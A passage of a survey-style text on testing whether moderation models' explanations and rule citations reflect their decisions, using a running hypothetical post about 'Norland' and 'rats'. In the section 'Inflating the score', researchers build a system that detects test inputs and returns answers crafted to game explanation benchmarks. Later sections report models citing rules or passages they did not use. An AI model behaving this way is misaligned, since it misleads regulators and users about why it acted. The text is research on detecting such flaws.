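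Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new model is not the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels very probably did inform the original model. If accuracy holds up, it is much less safe to infer that the original model ignored those pixels. Suppose an engineer deleted "rats" and similar words from every training post, and a new model did nearly as well by relying on phrases such as "people from". That would show that the posts contain other clues, but not that the original model had ignored "rats". ROAR also scores an explanation method as a whole, so it cannot assess the explanation of why one post was removed. A later critique, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026), reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results.

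Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that when removing words lowers a single trained model's confidence, the changed input is clearly the cause. Their own objection is that the model's response may reflect things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. For example, a model might learn to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain a rating, an engineer replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model's output for that symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and the engineer subtracts this arbitrary number from its output for the original word to get the fidelity score.

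Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed, so that the model learns how to treat such fragments. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. A platform that trains its own classifier could reasonably accept that loss, but an outside auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method.

More recent proposals change the test rather than the model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a measure that removes a limited number of randomly sampled elements, so that edited inputs stay closer to real ones. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a related unfairness in tests that blank out words in proportion to their attributed importance. These tests remove more of the input when an attribution spreads high values over many words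 than when it concentrates them on a few, so the paper adjusts for the expected information loss under each attribution. The resulting curves also help distinguish attributions that pick out a small sufficient set of words from those that cover the evidence more broadly.

### Inflating the score

The model's behaviour on edited text determines the fidelity score but has no effect on users, who never submit such text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to distinguish ordinary texts, rationales on their own and texts with their rationales deleted. Ordinary texts went to the original model. The system reported full confidence in the original label for a rationale on its own, and no confidence in it for a text without its rationale.

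On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness score of rationales based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. The system's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change, and its predictions and explanations for them stayed essentially the same.

Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a rival approach that scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. They could get optimal scores from it with highlights that only encoded the predicted label, for instance by highlighting a different punctuation mark for each label.

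These experiments show that a high fidelity score need not come from a good explanation. They involve deliberate manipulation, so they don't suggest that ordinary scores are usually this inflated. But they matter when a company reports scores on its own system to a regulator, who can't tell from the scores whether the system treats test inputs differently. A careful evaluator would also score random words on the same system, because a high score for those would warn that the system's other high scores may not reflect good explanations.

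### Do the measures agree in practice?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and used four attribution methods to explain its decisions on 10,000 test images. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the classifier.

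They first tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used a statistic that equals 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat rankings as unreliable if the value is below 0.65. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector. An average score over many images is therefore a poor guide to which method will best explain the next image.

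In one study, two fidelity measures agreed weakly or not at all. One measure deletes the pixels ranked most important first and records the fall in the model's confidence. The other correlates each pixel's importance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Across images, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.34 for one attribution method to 0.00 for SHAP. The top-scoring method also changed when deleted pixels were replaced with random colours instead of the average colour.

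The order of deletion mattered more. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, SHAP and a gradient method did best. When they deleted the least important first, which should barely affect the model if the ranking is right, those two fell behind and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector ranks large patches of plain colour last, and removing those loses little information whatever the classifier relies on. Similarly, a fixed list of words with "the" and "are" at the bottom would probably do well on the same test for many text classifiers, even though it contains no information about them.

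These results come from one small image classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such measures can be unreliable. They recommend repeating the checks on one's own model and data. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) builds on their work by changing how the model is trained, in order to make the rankings more consistent. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a reliable measure may still fail to measure what it is supposed to, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes when applying two of the same checks.

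Scores still disagree in recent work on models' internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested importance values for 116 internal features by adjusting the features and observing the effects. In the linear version of the test, SHAP's values had a correlation of 0.256 on a measure of importance, but −0.054 on a measure of direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A moderation team would need both importance and direction, because knowing that the word "mayor" mattered is not much use without knowing whether it counted for or against the author.

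*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is good advice, but several measures based on deletion may share the same faults. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) offer a different kind of test. They make small changes to a text, such as swapping in a synonym or altering a few characters, until the model changes its decision. Since the model has treated two nearly identical texts differently, a faithful explanation should differ between them too. If changing "rats" to "ratz" reversed the decision on the Norland post and the attribution stayed the same, that would count against the attribution. Passing the test proves much less, because an explanation can change for the wrong reasons, so Manna and Sett call the test necessary but not sufficient.

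### What a high score proves

The comprehensiveness of 0.71 for "rats" shows that deleting the word changes this model's output for this post. The engineer can strengthen the claim by trying other changes. If the model's score also fell when she replaced "rats" with "farmers", she could no longer attribute the drop to broken grammar, but she would still know only how the model responds to the versions she tried.

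The model's dependence on "rats" does not show which rule it applied, or whether it applied one at all. A model that detects comparisons with animals could depend on that word, but so could one that detects insults in general or one that reacts to the word wherever it appears. Testing the model on a biology teacher's post about rats might distinguish the last possibility from the other two, but that would be a new experiment.

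The two scores also don't show whether the model took the exception for quoted speech into account, so the counterfactual test on "The mayor said" is still needed. Deleting "rats" leaves no insult to excuse, and keeping only "rats" removes the attribution to the mayor along with the rest of the post. A model that gave the quotation no weight could therefore produce exactly the same scores as one that gave it some weight, but too little.

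The scores also don't measure whether the removal was right. If the mayor had posted "People from Norland are rats" himself, "rats" might well have had the same comprehensiveness, and removing his post would have been correct under rule 2. The engineer would calculate the score the same way for both posts, using only the model's outputs and not rule 2 or rule 5.

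## How moderation systems cite policy rules

The citation of rule 2 connects the Norland removal to a written rule, which a fidelity score does not do. How much the citation reveals about the removal depends on how the system produced the citation.

Some moderation systems prompt a model to make a decision and quote the policy that supports it. Others select or supply the relevant rules before the model decides. A few break the decision into small answers or votes, record them, and compute the outcome from the record. The link between citation and decision is weakest in the first method and strongest in the last.

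### Quoting the policy in support of a decision

The easiest way to get a citation is to ask the model for one. The operator puts the policy in the model's prompt, has the model label the post, and then asks it which passages support the label. The citation may be a post-rationalization, since the model could label the post "remove" because it contains the word "rats" and cite rule 2 only afterward.

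*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) collects such quotations for posts on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts that members of the team labelled by hand. The team divided the policy into 177 rules: 11 definitions of labels such as "rude" and "intolerance", 88 principles and guidelines, and 78 detailed rules on scope and exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the team took the detailed rules from Hive, whose software applies several of Bluesky's labels automatically.

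For 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the researchers asked models for a short justification and supporting excerpts from the policy. Gemma4, an open model from Google, never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, never cited 47.5%. Neither model ever cited 40.1% of the rules.

These figures don't show that the models ignored half the policy. The posts came from nine categories, so many rules probably didn't apply to any of them. Half of the 177 rules are principles and guidelines, which are harder to quote against a particular post than definitions are. A rule can also influence a decision without appearing in the justification.

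Majumdar and colleagues also ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The correlation between gemma4's and qwen3.5's rankings was 0.82 on posts where the two models chose the same label and 0.58 on posts where they chose different labels. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. For gemma4 and Google's Gemini 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

Models that applied the rules they cited would produce this pattern, but so would models that chose a label some other way and then looked up the matching rules. Two models that label a picture "porn" will both find the definition of "porn", however they chose the label. The correlations therefore can't show whether a model used a rule to make its decision or added it afterwards.

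When gemma4 labelled a post "rude" and qwen3.5 called it safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of "rude", while qwen3.5 cited the exceptions. Two models could disagree about the Norland post in the same way, with one removing it under rule 2 and the other leaving it up under rule 5. Both quotations would be genuine and fit their verdicts, so the citations alone couldn't settle which verdict was right.

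For each disagreement between the models, two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had found better support for its own decision. Their agreement was low on both questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the decisions and 0.25 for the support. In the cases where one model chose "rude" and the other chose safe, the two researchers agreed on the better support 60% of the time but on the better decision only 40% of the time. Apparently, a person can see that a rule supports a decision without agreeing with the decision.

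### Finding the rules before the decision

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe the Contextual Policy Engine, a system that looks up rules before classifying content. They work for Contextual AI, which sells the system. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.

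The software first splits the policy into short passages. When a post arrives, an embedding search turns the post and the passages into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and selects the passages closest to the post. A second model reranks these by relevance. A component called the orchestrator combines the best passages with the post and a set of instructions, and a language model returns a verdict, a policy category and a short explanation. Contextual AI trained this language model to rely on the documents it receives rather than on what it learned earlier.

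Willats and colleagues give the example of a post that reads "Muslims belong in a zoo." The engine returned "Out of Policy" with the category "Dehumanization", and explained that the policy defines comparisons with animals as a denial of human dignity. A moderator who can see the retrieved passage can check that claim in a few seconds.

Willats and colleagues say that the retrieved passages give a "precise *ante-hoc* explanation", meaning one that exists before the decision. The passages do exist before the decision, but the language model may use one of them, several or none. The written explanation is a separate output, and Willats and colleagues suggest that another model could write it by summarizing the passages. Such a summary can be accurate without identifying what determined the decision.

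Retrieval provides evidence about which passages did not affect a decision. If the model never received a passage, its text can't have affected the decision, except through anything similar the model had learned in training. The models in the ModerationBench study received all the rules before they decided, so nobody could exclude any rule on this basis.

Suppose the platform in the Norland case has a long policy and the engine keeps only the three passages that best match the post. The post mentions people, a nationality and rats, so the search finds rule 2 and two other rules, one about slurs and one about insulting public officials. Rule 5, the exception for quoted speech, shares few words with the post, so it ranks seventh and is left out. The model then removes the post and correctly cites rule 2. Someone reading the retrieval log could see what went wrong, because rule 5 is missing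 from it. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that a search of a long policy may not return the most relevant sections.

Willats and colleagues tested the engine's verdicts on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 sentences built largely from templates. The engine wrongly flagged 43 of the 1,165 harmless sentences, which include negated hate and replies that challenge hateful speech. This is a good result on a set that includes cases somewhat like the Norland post. However, the vendor ran the test, and the sentences are much tidier than real posts. Willats and colleagues did not evaluate the explanations and list doing so as future work.

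Developers supply the policy directly to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which avoids the risk of a missed passage, and readers can search the models' written reasoning for where a rule first appears. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on the models, warns that this reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. For example, a model might reason from a ban on "any negative statement about a nationality" when rule 2 prohibits only comparisons with animals.

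The warning follows from OpenAI's choice to put no direct training pressure on what the models write in their reasoning. A model rewarded for tidy, policy-compliant reasoning might learn to produce it whatever had driven the verdict, which would make the reasoning less useful for finding errors. Unpolished reasoning is more useful to an engineer investigating errors, but a platform that copied it into a notice to a user could end up citing a rule that doesn't exist.

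A model given a policy can still misapply it. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the model classified the text correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI trained the larger one scored 32.5%. OpenAI does not state how many policies each test included, so it is hard to tell how often the models were wrong about any single policy.

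### Computing the decision from a record

A system can tie its explanation to its decision much more closely if it calculates the decision from recorded parts. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) splits a rule into questions, each with written criteria for answering yes, no or unknown. A model called the judge answers one question at a time and gives a probability for each answer. A decision tree uses the answers to determine the next question and the outcome.

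For the Norland post, the first question could be whether the text compares people to animals because of their nationality. If the judge answered yes, the second would be whether the author quotes the comparison to report or condemn it. The post would stay up if the judge answered yes again. Otherwise it would come down, and the author would see from the record that the second answer was the one to dispute.

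Gao and colleagues tried this on a Chinese advertising rule that prohibits claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the development of minors. Their 65 shop listings included 18 violations. When they asked the judge about the whole rule in one question, it flagged all 18 but also 24 compliant listings. When they asked about the claim and the exemption separately, the false alarms fell to 5, but the system missed 3 violations.

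One missed listing advertised a "height-growth artifact" made of seaweed calcium. The judge correctly found a claim about height. It then answered the question about minors with yes, at a probability of 0.51, even though the listing mentions no child or age. If a reviewer changes that one answer and reruns the rule, the system finds the violation.

The record shows where the error occurred but not why. The judge in this test, a commercial model called Jev, returns answers and probabilities without reasons. The word "calcium" may have counted as a sign that the product was for children, or the judge may have had no real basis for choosing between yes and no. To find out, an engineer would have to go back to deleting words and watching the probability, which has the same difficulties as fidelity scores. Because the rule was split, she would only have to investigate one narrow question instead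 of the whole removal.

The answers also depend heavily on the judge. Gao and colleagues put the same question to two judges for 5,243 cases from ShARC, a dataset of questions about whether a written rule applies to someone's situation. One judge answered yes 199 times and never answered unknown. The other, Jev, answered yes 2,156 times and unknown 1,244 times. A recorded yes is therefore one model's reading of the question, which may differ from what the policy's writers meant.

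For ShARC, software also chose the order of the questions. At each point in the tree it takes the cases that have reached that point and selects the question with the greatest information gain:

information gain = H(all cases) − sum over answers of [ share of cases with that answer × H(cases with that answer) ]

H is entropy, which measures how mixed the correct outcomes are. It is 0 if every case has the same outcome and 1 if two outcomes are equally common. Suppose four of eight posts should come down and the other four should stay up, so H is 1. The judge answers yes to "Does the post compare people to animals?" for five posts, four of which should come down. It answers no for the other three, all of which should stay up. The entropy is 0.72 for the five and 0 for the three, so the gain is 1 − (5/8 × 0.72) = 0.55.

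A tree built this way reflects the judge's habits as well as the logic of the rules. A person would probably start by asking whether the rule is relevant to the user's question. In the ShARC tree, the first question is whether the facts confirm a required condition, and relevance is considered only if the answer is unknown. Two of the tree's questions can't change the outcome, because every answer to them leads to the same decision. The judge answered one or the other in 1,786 of the 8,276 test cases. A step can therefore be part of the recorded path without affecting the decision, although here anyone can see that by reading the tree.

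This transparency reduced accuracy only slightly on ShARC. The tree was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 68.2% when the same judge gave the final answer directly.

*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that moderates Reddit comments using recorded votes from several small language models, called experts. No human experts take part. In one version, each of five models specializes in one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam, and answers only True or False to whether a comment is undesirable. The system weights each vote by how relevant that model appears to be. In one voting scheme, it removes the comment if the weights of the True votes add up to more than 0.5.

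Suppose the model for "Civility and Respect" has a weight of 0.55 for the Norland post and votes True, while the other four share the remaining 0.45 and vote False. The total weight for True is 0.55, so the post comes down, even though four of the five models voted to keep it. When a classifier set the weights, a single model determined 69% of the decisions in the five-model version.

After the vote, GPT-4o turns the log into an explanation for moderators. The explanation includes a recommendation, the model with the greatest weight, and the level of agreement. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations, four from each of 30 Reddit communities, and judged them all reliable.

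The evaluation tested whether the explanation matched the log. This matters because a summary that misreported the votes would be useless. But the log contains only votes, weights and confidence levels, so even a perfect summary of it can't include the reasons for a vote. If the civility model voted to remove the Norland post, the explanation would report the vote correctly without showing whether the words "The mayor said" affected it.

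In one part of the explanation, GPT-4o goes beyond the log and lists up to three "salient spans", phrases in the comment that probably led to the outcome. It selects them by reading the comment after the vote. A moderator could easily mistake them for a computed rationale, because they appear in the section labelled "Trace", next to the recorded decision and confidence level.

The named norm is also less certain than the 120 out of 120 result suggests. The classifier that sets the weights identified the right kind of violation in only 62% of test comments. The categories are also broad. "Bad-Faith or Unsubstantiated Arguments", for instance, includes an anime community's rule against heavily sexual content. To create the training labels, the researchers gave GPT-4o comments that moderators had already removed and told it to name the rule each one most likely broke, even if none seemed to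 apply. Two of the researchers checked 140 of these labels and found 87% accurate, but the models still learned to associate removals with rules that GPT-4o had chosen afterwards.

### Checking a citation

A person can check a moderation system's citations against the policy without knowing anything about the model or how it produced them. They can see whether the quoted words appear in the policy, whether the cited rule applies to the post, whether it is the right rule, and whether the post falls under an exception.

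A text search is enough to check whether a quotation appears in the policy, and it catches the kind of invented policy language that OpenAI warns about. Gao and colleagues apply a similar check to quotations from the listing being judged. Their system accepts a reviewer's correction as training data only if the phrase the reviewer quotes as evidence appears in the listing. A bare rule number is a weaker citation because, in a policy with five rules, any number from 1 to 5 will pass the check.

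The next check, which researchers call citation support, is whether the cited text backs the decision. The citation of rule 2 passes because the post contains the kind of comparison the rule prohibits. A reviewer who sees only the post and rule 2 has good reason to approve the citation.

Picking the right rule from the whole policy is a harder test for a system. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that return choices and probabilities instead of text. They used HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 Facebook hate speech policies, to compare how often each model detected a violation with how often it chose the right policy.

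| Model | Information supplied | Violations flagged | Violations matched to the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Written policies | 98.2% | 27.6% |
| Jev | Written policies and five similar past cases | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| Laya | Written policies | 100% | 10.4% |
| Laya | Written policies and five similar past cases | 99.7% | 25.4% |

Given only the written policies, Jev caught nearly every violation but named the right policy for little more than a quarter of them. A platform that measured only whether the right posts came down would miss this problem, and many of the affected users would be given the wrong rule as the reason. Laya did even worse, and it caught every violation largely because it flagged content indiscriminately.

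Past cases helped a great deal, but they also show that a correct citation proves little. In another test, Mazzoni and Failla withheld the written policies and replaced their names with arbitrary codes. Jev saw only five similar cases, each with the code of the policy it had broken or a note that it had broken none. It chose the right code for 40.7% of violations, compared with 27.6% when it had the policies to read. The task was easier in one respect, because Jev had to choose only among the codes in those five cases. But a system can evidently name the right rule without seeing its text, by finding a similar post and copying its label. Testing whether the rule's text affected the decision requires removing or changing the rule.

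Reddit rules were difficult too. PluRule pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that did not, so a system that always answers "no rules broken" is right half the time. On the test set, Jev was right 48.4% of the time with the rules alone and 53.6% with past cases added. In published results that Mazzoni and Failla list for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting was right 55.0% of the time when it saw only the comment, and named the exact rule for 40.9% of violations. The best result with fuller context was 57.7%. In the six largest communities, where more past cases were available, adding them raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%.

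In practice, a post can break several rules, and one rule can cancel another, but these tests assume that each violation breaks only one. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of these complications with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three versions of a policy. In the first, the rules are independent. The second adds exceptions and conditional requirements, and the third expresses the policy in invented concepts that models can't know from training. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, about six on average.

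| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

This is a strict standard, since one wrong rule spoils the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, which pools the rules in the model's lists and the correct lists and gives the share found in only one of the two. With exceptions and conditions, this share was 15.3% for GPT-5.5 but 52.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, so a few near misses don't explain the smaller systems' low scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts reviewed samples and agreed with over 90% of the labels, so some of the benchmark's labels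 may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found that when a policy contained exceptions, most models made errors mainly on those exceptions. Often a model applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. GPT-5.5 also made a mistake closer to the Norland case, even when the rules were independent. It sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as one the chatbot endorsed.

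In the part of the benchmark with exceptions and conditions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's rate of fully correct answers rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the evaluators asked about one rule at a time and organized the relevant parts of the policy for it. Its main difficulty was evidently working out which rules affect each other. This supports the approach behind SemTree, where people can put the exemption next to the prohibition before any post arrives. Asking about one rule at a time also takes many runs, one for each of the about 29 rules in a policy from this part of the benchmark.

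*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models know these relationships. It takes 93 elementary rules from the published policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok and asks models how pairs of rules interact. One rule may override another (as rule 5 overrides rule 2), be a precondition for it or change its limits, or the two may be independent. The best of ten models scored 64.8 out of 100 on a measure that weights each type of relationship equally, and some models designed for safety work scored below 7.

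Lu and colleagues also tested judgments of whether a case contains enough information to decide, and the best score was 64.5. Some cases don't contain enough. If the Norland author had posted only a picture of the mayor's words, with no caption, nobody could tell from the post whether she was condemning them or spreading them. Citing rule 2 or rule 5 would then be premature, and the system should ask for context or pass the case to a person.

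The actual post does contain enough information, so a checker who reads rule 5 will reject the citation that looked sound with rule 2 alone. The quotation is genuine and rule 2 describes the words in the post, but they don't support the removal once rule 5 is taken into account. A platform could catch this error by linking each prohibition to its exceptions, so that anyone checking a citation of rule 2 would also see rule 5.

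## Testing whether a cited rule affected the decision

Rule 2 describes the words in the Norland post, but that doesn't show that the rule influenced the model. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the policy and run the model again.

### Support and faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. Their formal definition of a faithful citation requires both this support and a causal effect of the document on the statement. For moderation, it is more useful to treat support and causal effect separately, because a rule can influence a decision that it doesn't justify.

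Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document saying that the capital is Berlin and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model almost certainly learned the answer in training. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document because the wording matches, the document supports the answer, but the citation is not faithful because the model didn't use the document. If it instead cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is still unfaithful, and the document doesn't support the answer either. A reader who sees the first document cited can't tell whether the model used it or only matched it afterwards, since the output is the same in both cases.

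Many platforms ban comparing people to animals. A moderation model that learned this in training could likewise remove the Norland post without being given a policy.

Wallat and colleagues describe two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer from other evidence or from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Their experiment tests the second condition, while tests that remove or change a rule are closer to the first.

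### Moving a citation with planted words

In the planting test, a researcher has the model answer a question from several documents and notes which document it cites for a statement. She then adds a few words of that statement to the end of a different document and runs the model again, keeping the document it first cited available. If the citation moves to the altered document, the model was probably matching words rather than reporting where its answer came from.

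Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They planted short fragments such as "Emperor penguin" in a document. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it came from a random source (116 of the 936 runs in which the original statement reappeared).

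These figures lack a control. Some of the altered documents might have received a citation without any planted words, and the experiment doesn't show how many. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a run with nothing planted. They then calculated

attributable rate = share citing the altered document with planted words − share citing it without them

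For one question, the researchers asked their baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

In the main version of the test, the altered passage is one that the model retrieved but did not cite. The control rate is then zero almost by definition, because the input without the four planted words is identical to the original, and the researchers used settings under which the model always returns the same output for the same input.

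The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they were cited, so the baseline model cited them in 100% of cases without planted words. With planted words, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, but without the control, the 79% to 90% would look like very widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, which is a real effect but much smaller than the raw rates.

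The table gives the attributable rates for uncited passages. The questions in the first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and those in RAGTruth draw on other web pages.

| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

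On the three Wikipedia datasets, 145 of the baseline model's 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight. The much lower rate on RAGTruth suggests that the rate depends heavily on the material, so a single figure can't describe the model in general.

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the baseline model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None of them had a significantly lower rate than the baseline. R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points, though the difference was not significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test. The lack of improvement is to be expected, because the rewards have no term for citing the right passage, so an agent that finds the answer in one passage and cites another is not penalized.

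The evidence against a large improvement is stronger than the evidence against a small one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which would halve the baseline rate on NQ. The agents had also been trained to search over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline.

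Khan and Bhuyan also point out another possible interpretation of a moved citation. With the planted words added, the cartoon summary does state that Heath Ledger plays the Joker. The prompt instructed the model to answer from the passages, so citing this one could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each interpretation fits.

Even if the citation stays the same, the model may have answered from memory and attached the best-matching passage both times. The test measures how easily copied words attract a citation, but it doesn't show which passage, if any, produced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. But they always plant the words at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring the ends of passages.

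All of this evidence comes from question answering, so applying it to moderation is an inference. A guardrail model trained only to return correct verdicts would probably have no particular tendency to cite the rule it used. An engineer could also adapt the test by copying a phrase from the model's explanation into an unrelated rule and checking whether the citation moves to that rule. However, if she added "comparing people to rats" to the spam rule's list of prohibited things, that rule would then cover the post, and citing it would be correct. "People from Norland" would be safer because it changes the wording without adding a prohibition.

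### Removing the cited rule

A more direct test for moderation is to delete the rule and see whether the verdict changes. In *LPG*, a paper on guardrails that follow user-supplied policies, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke at least one rule and removed only the broken rules from the policy. The correct verdict then became "safe", provided that the dataset's list of broken rules was complete.

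After the rule that made a text unsafe was removed, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, labelled the text "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with written reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail model designed to follow policies that users write, did so in only 36% of cases and still called the text unsafe in the other 64%.

When Li and colleagues removed every rule, all three models called most texts safe, and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. DynaGuard apparently needs some rules in the prompt before it will flag content, but often doesn't need the rule that the text breaks. If it correctly cited that rule when given the full policy, the citation would be supported in all of these cases but unfaithful in many of them.

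The comparison between the models is less certain because the definition of the flip rate doesn't specify how to count violations that a model missed even with the full policy. Suppose a model detects 40 of 100 violations with the full policy, and changes 4 of those 40 verdicts to "safe" when the rules are removed. If the 60 missed violations count as flips, the rate is 64%. If only detected violations count, it is 10%. Inflation from missed violations is a serious possibility for Qwen3-4B, whose F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9%, compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard. (F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) A fair comparison would include only violations that each model had detected.

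Deleting a rule also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, so a verdict may change for either of those reasons and not because the rule is missing. In another test, Li and colleagues kept every rule and changed only the order. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were about 80% consistent across the orderings. DynaGuard's were about 87% consistent, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

The remedy is the same as for planting. An engineer should also delete a rule that has nothing to do with the post, and calculate

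effect of the cited rule = share of verdicts that change without it − share that change without an unrelated rule

If 30% of verdicts changed without the cited rule and 25% changed without an unrelated one, the cited rule would account for very little.

Li and colleagues' results for DynaGuard show that, contrary to a common assumption, a model can be designed to apply written policies, do fairly well on a benchmark of policy violations, and still return many verdicts that don't depend on those policies. They also conclude that specialized training had "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but this claim is less secure. It is based on one specialized model, and the general-purpose model in the comparison is half its size, so it can't be the model DynaGuard started from.

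### Changing the policy instead

When a rule is deleted, the model may fill the gap from its training. Another approach is to replace the rule with one that requires the opposite verdict. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for pictures in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs each of 265 images with an average of between seven and eight policies. For example, a medical platform's policy might allow a picture of a naked body in an educational setting, while a family platform's policy blocks all nudity.

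The researchers had three models identify simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical context, and took the majority answer. Software then applied the policy's rules to those facts to produce the correct verdict, so the verdicts change only when the policy requires it.

Under the paired score, an image counts as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under both a policy that allows the image and one that blocks it. A model that gives the same verdict under both policies scores 0%, and one that flips a coin for each verdict averages 25%.

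| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have almost the same F1, but their paired scores differ by more than 40 points. GuardReasoner-VL, a guardrail that writes out its reasoning, gives nearly the same verdict when the policy changes. A platform that measured only F1 would not detect that GPT-5.4 responds to its rules while GuardReasoner-VL hardly does.

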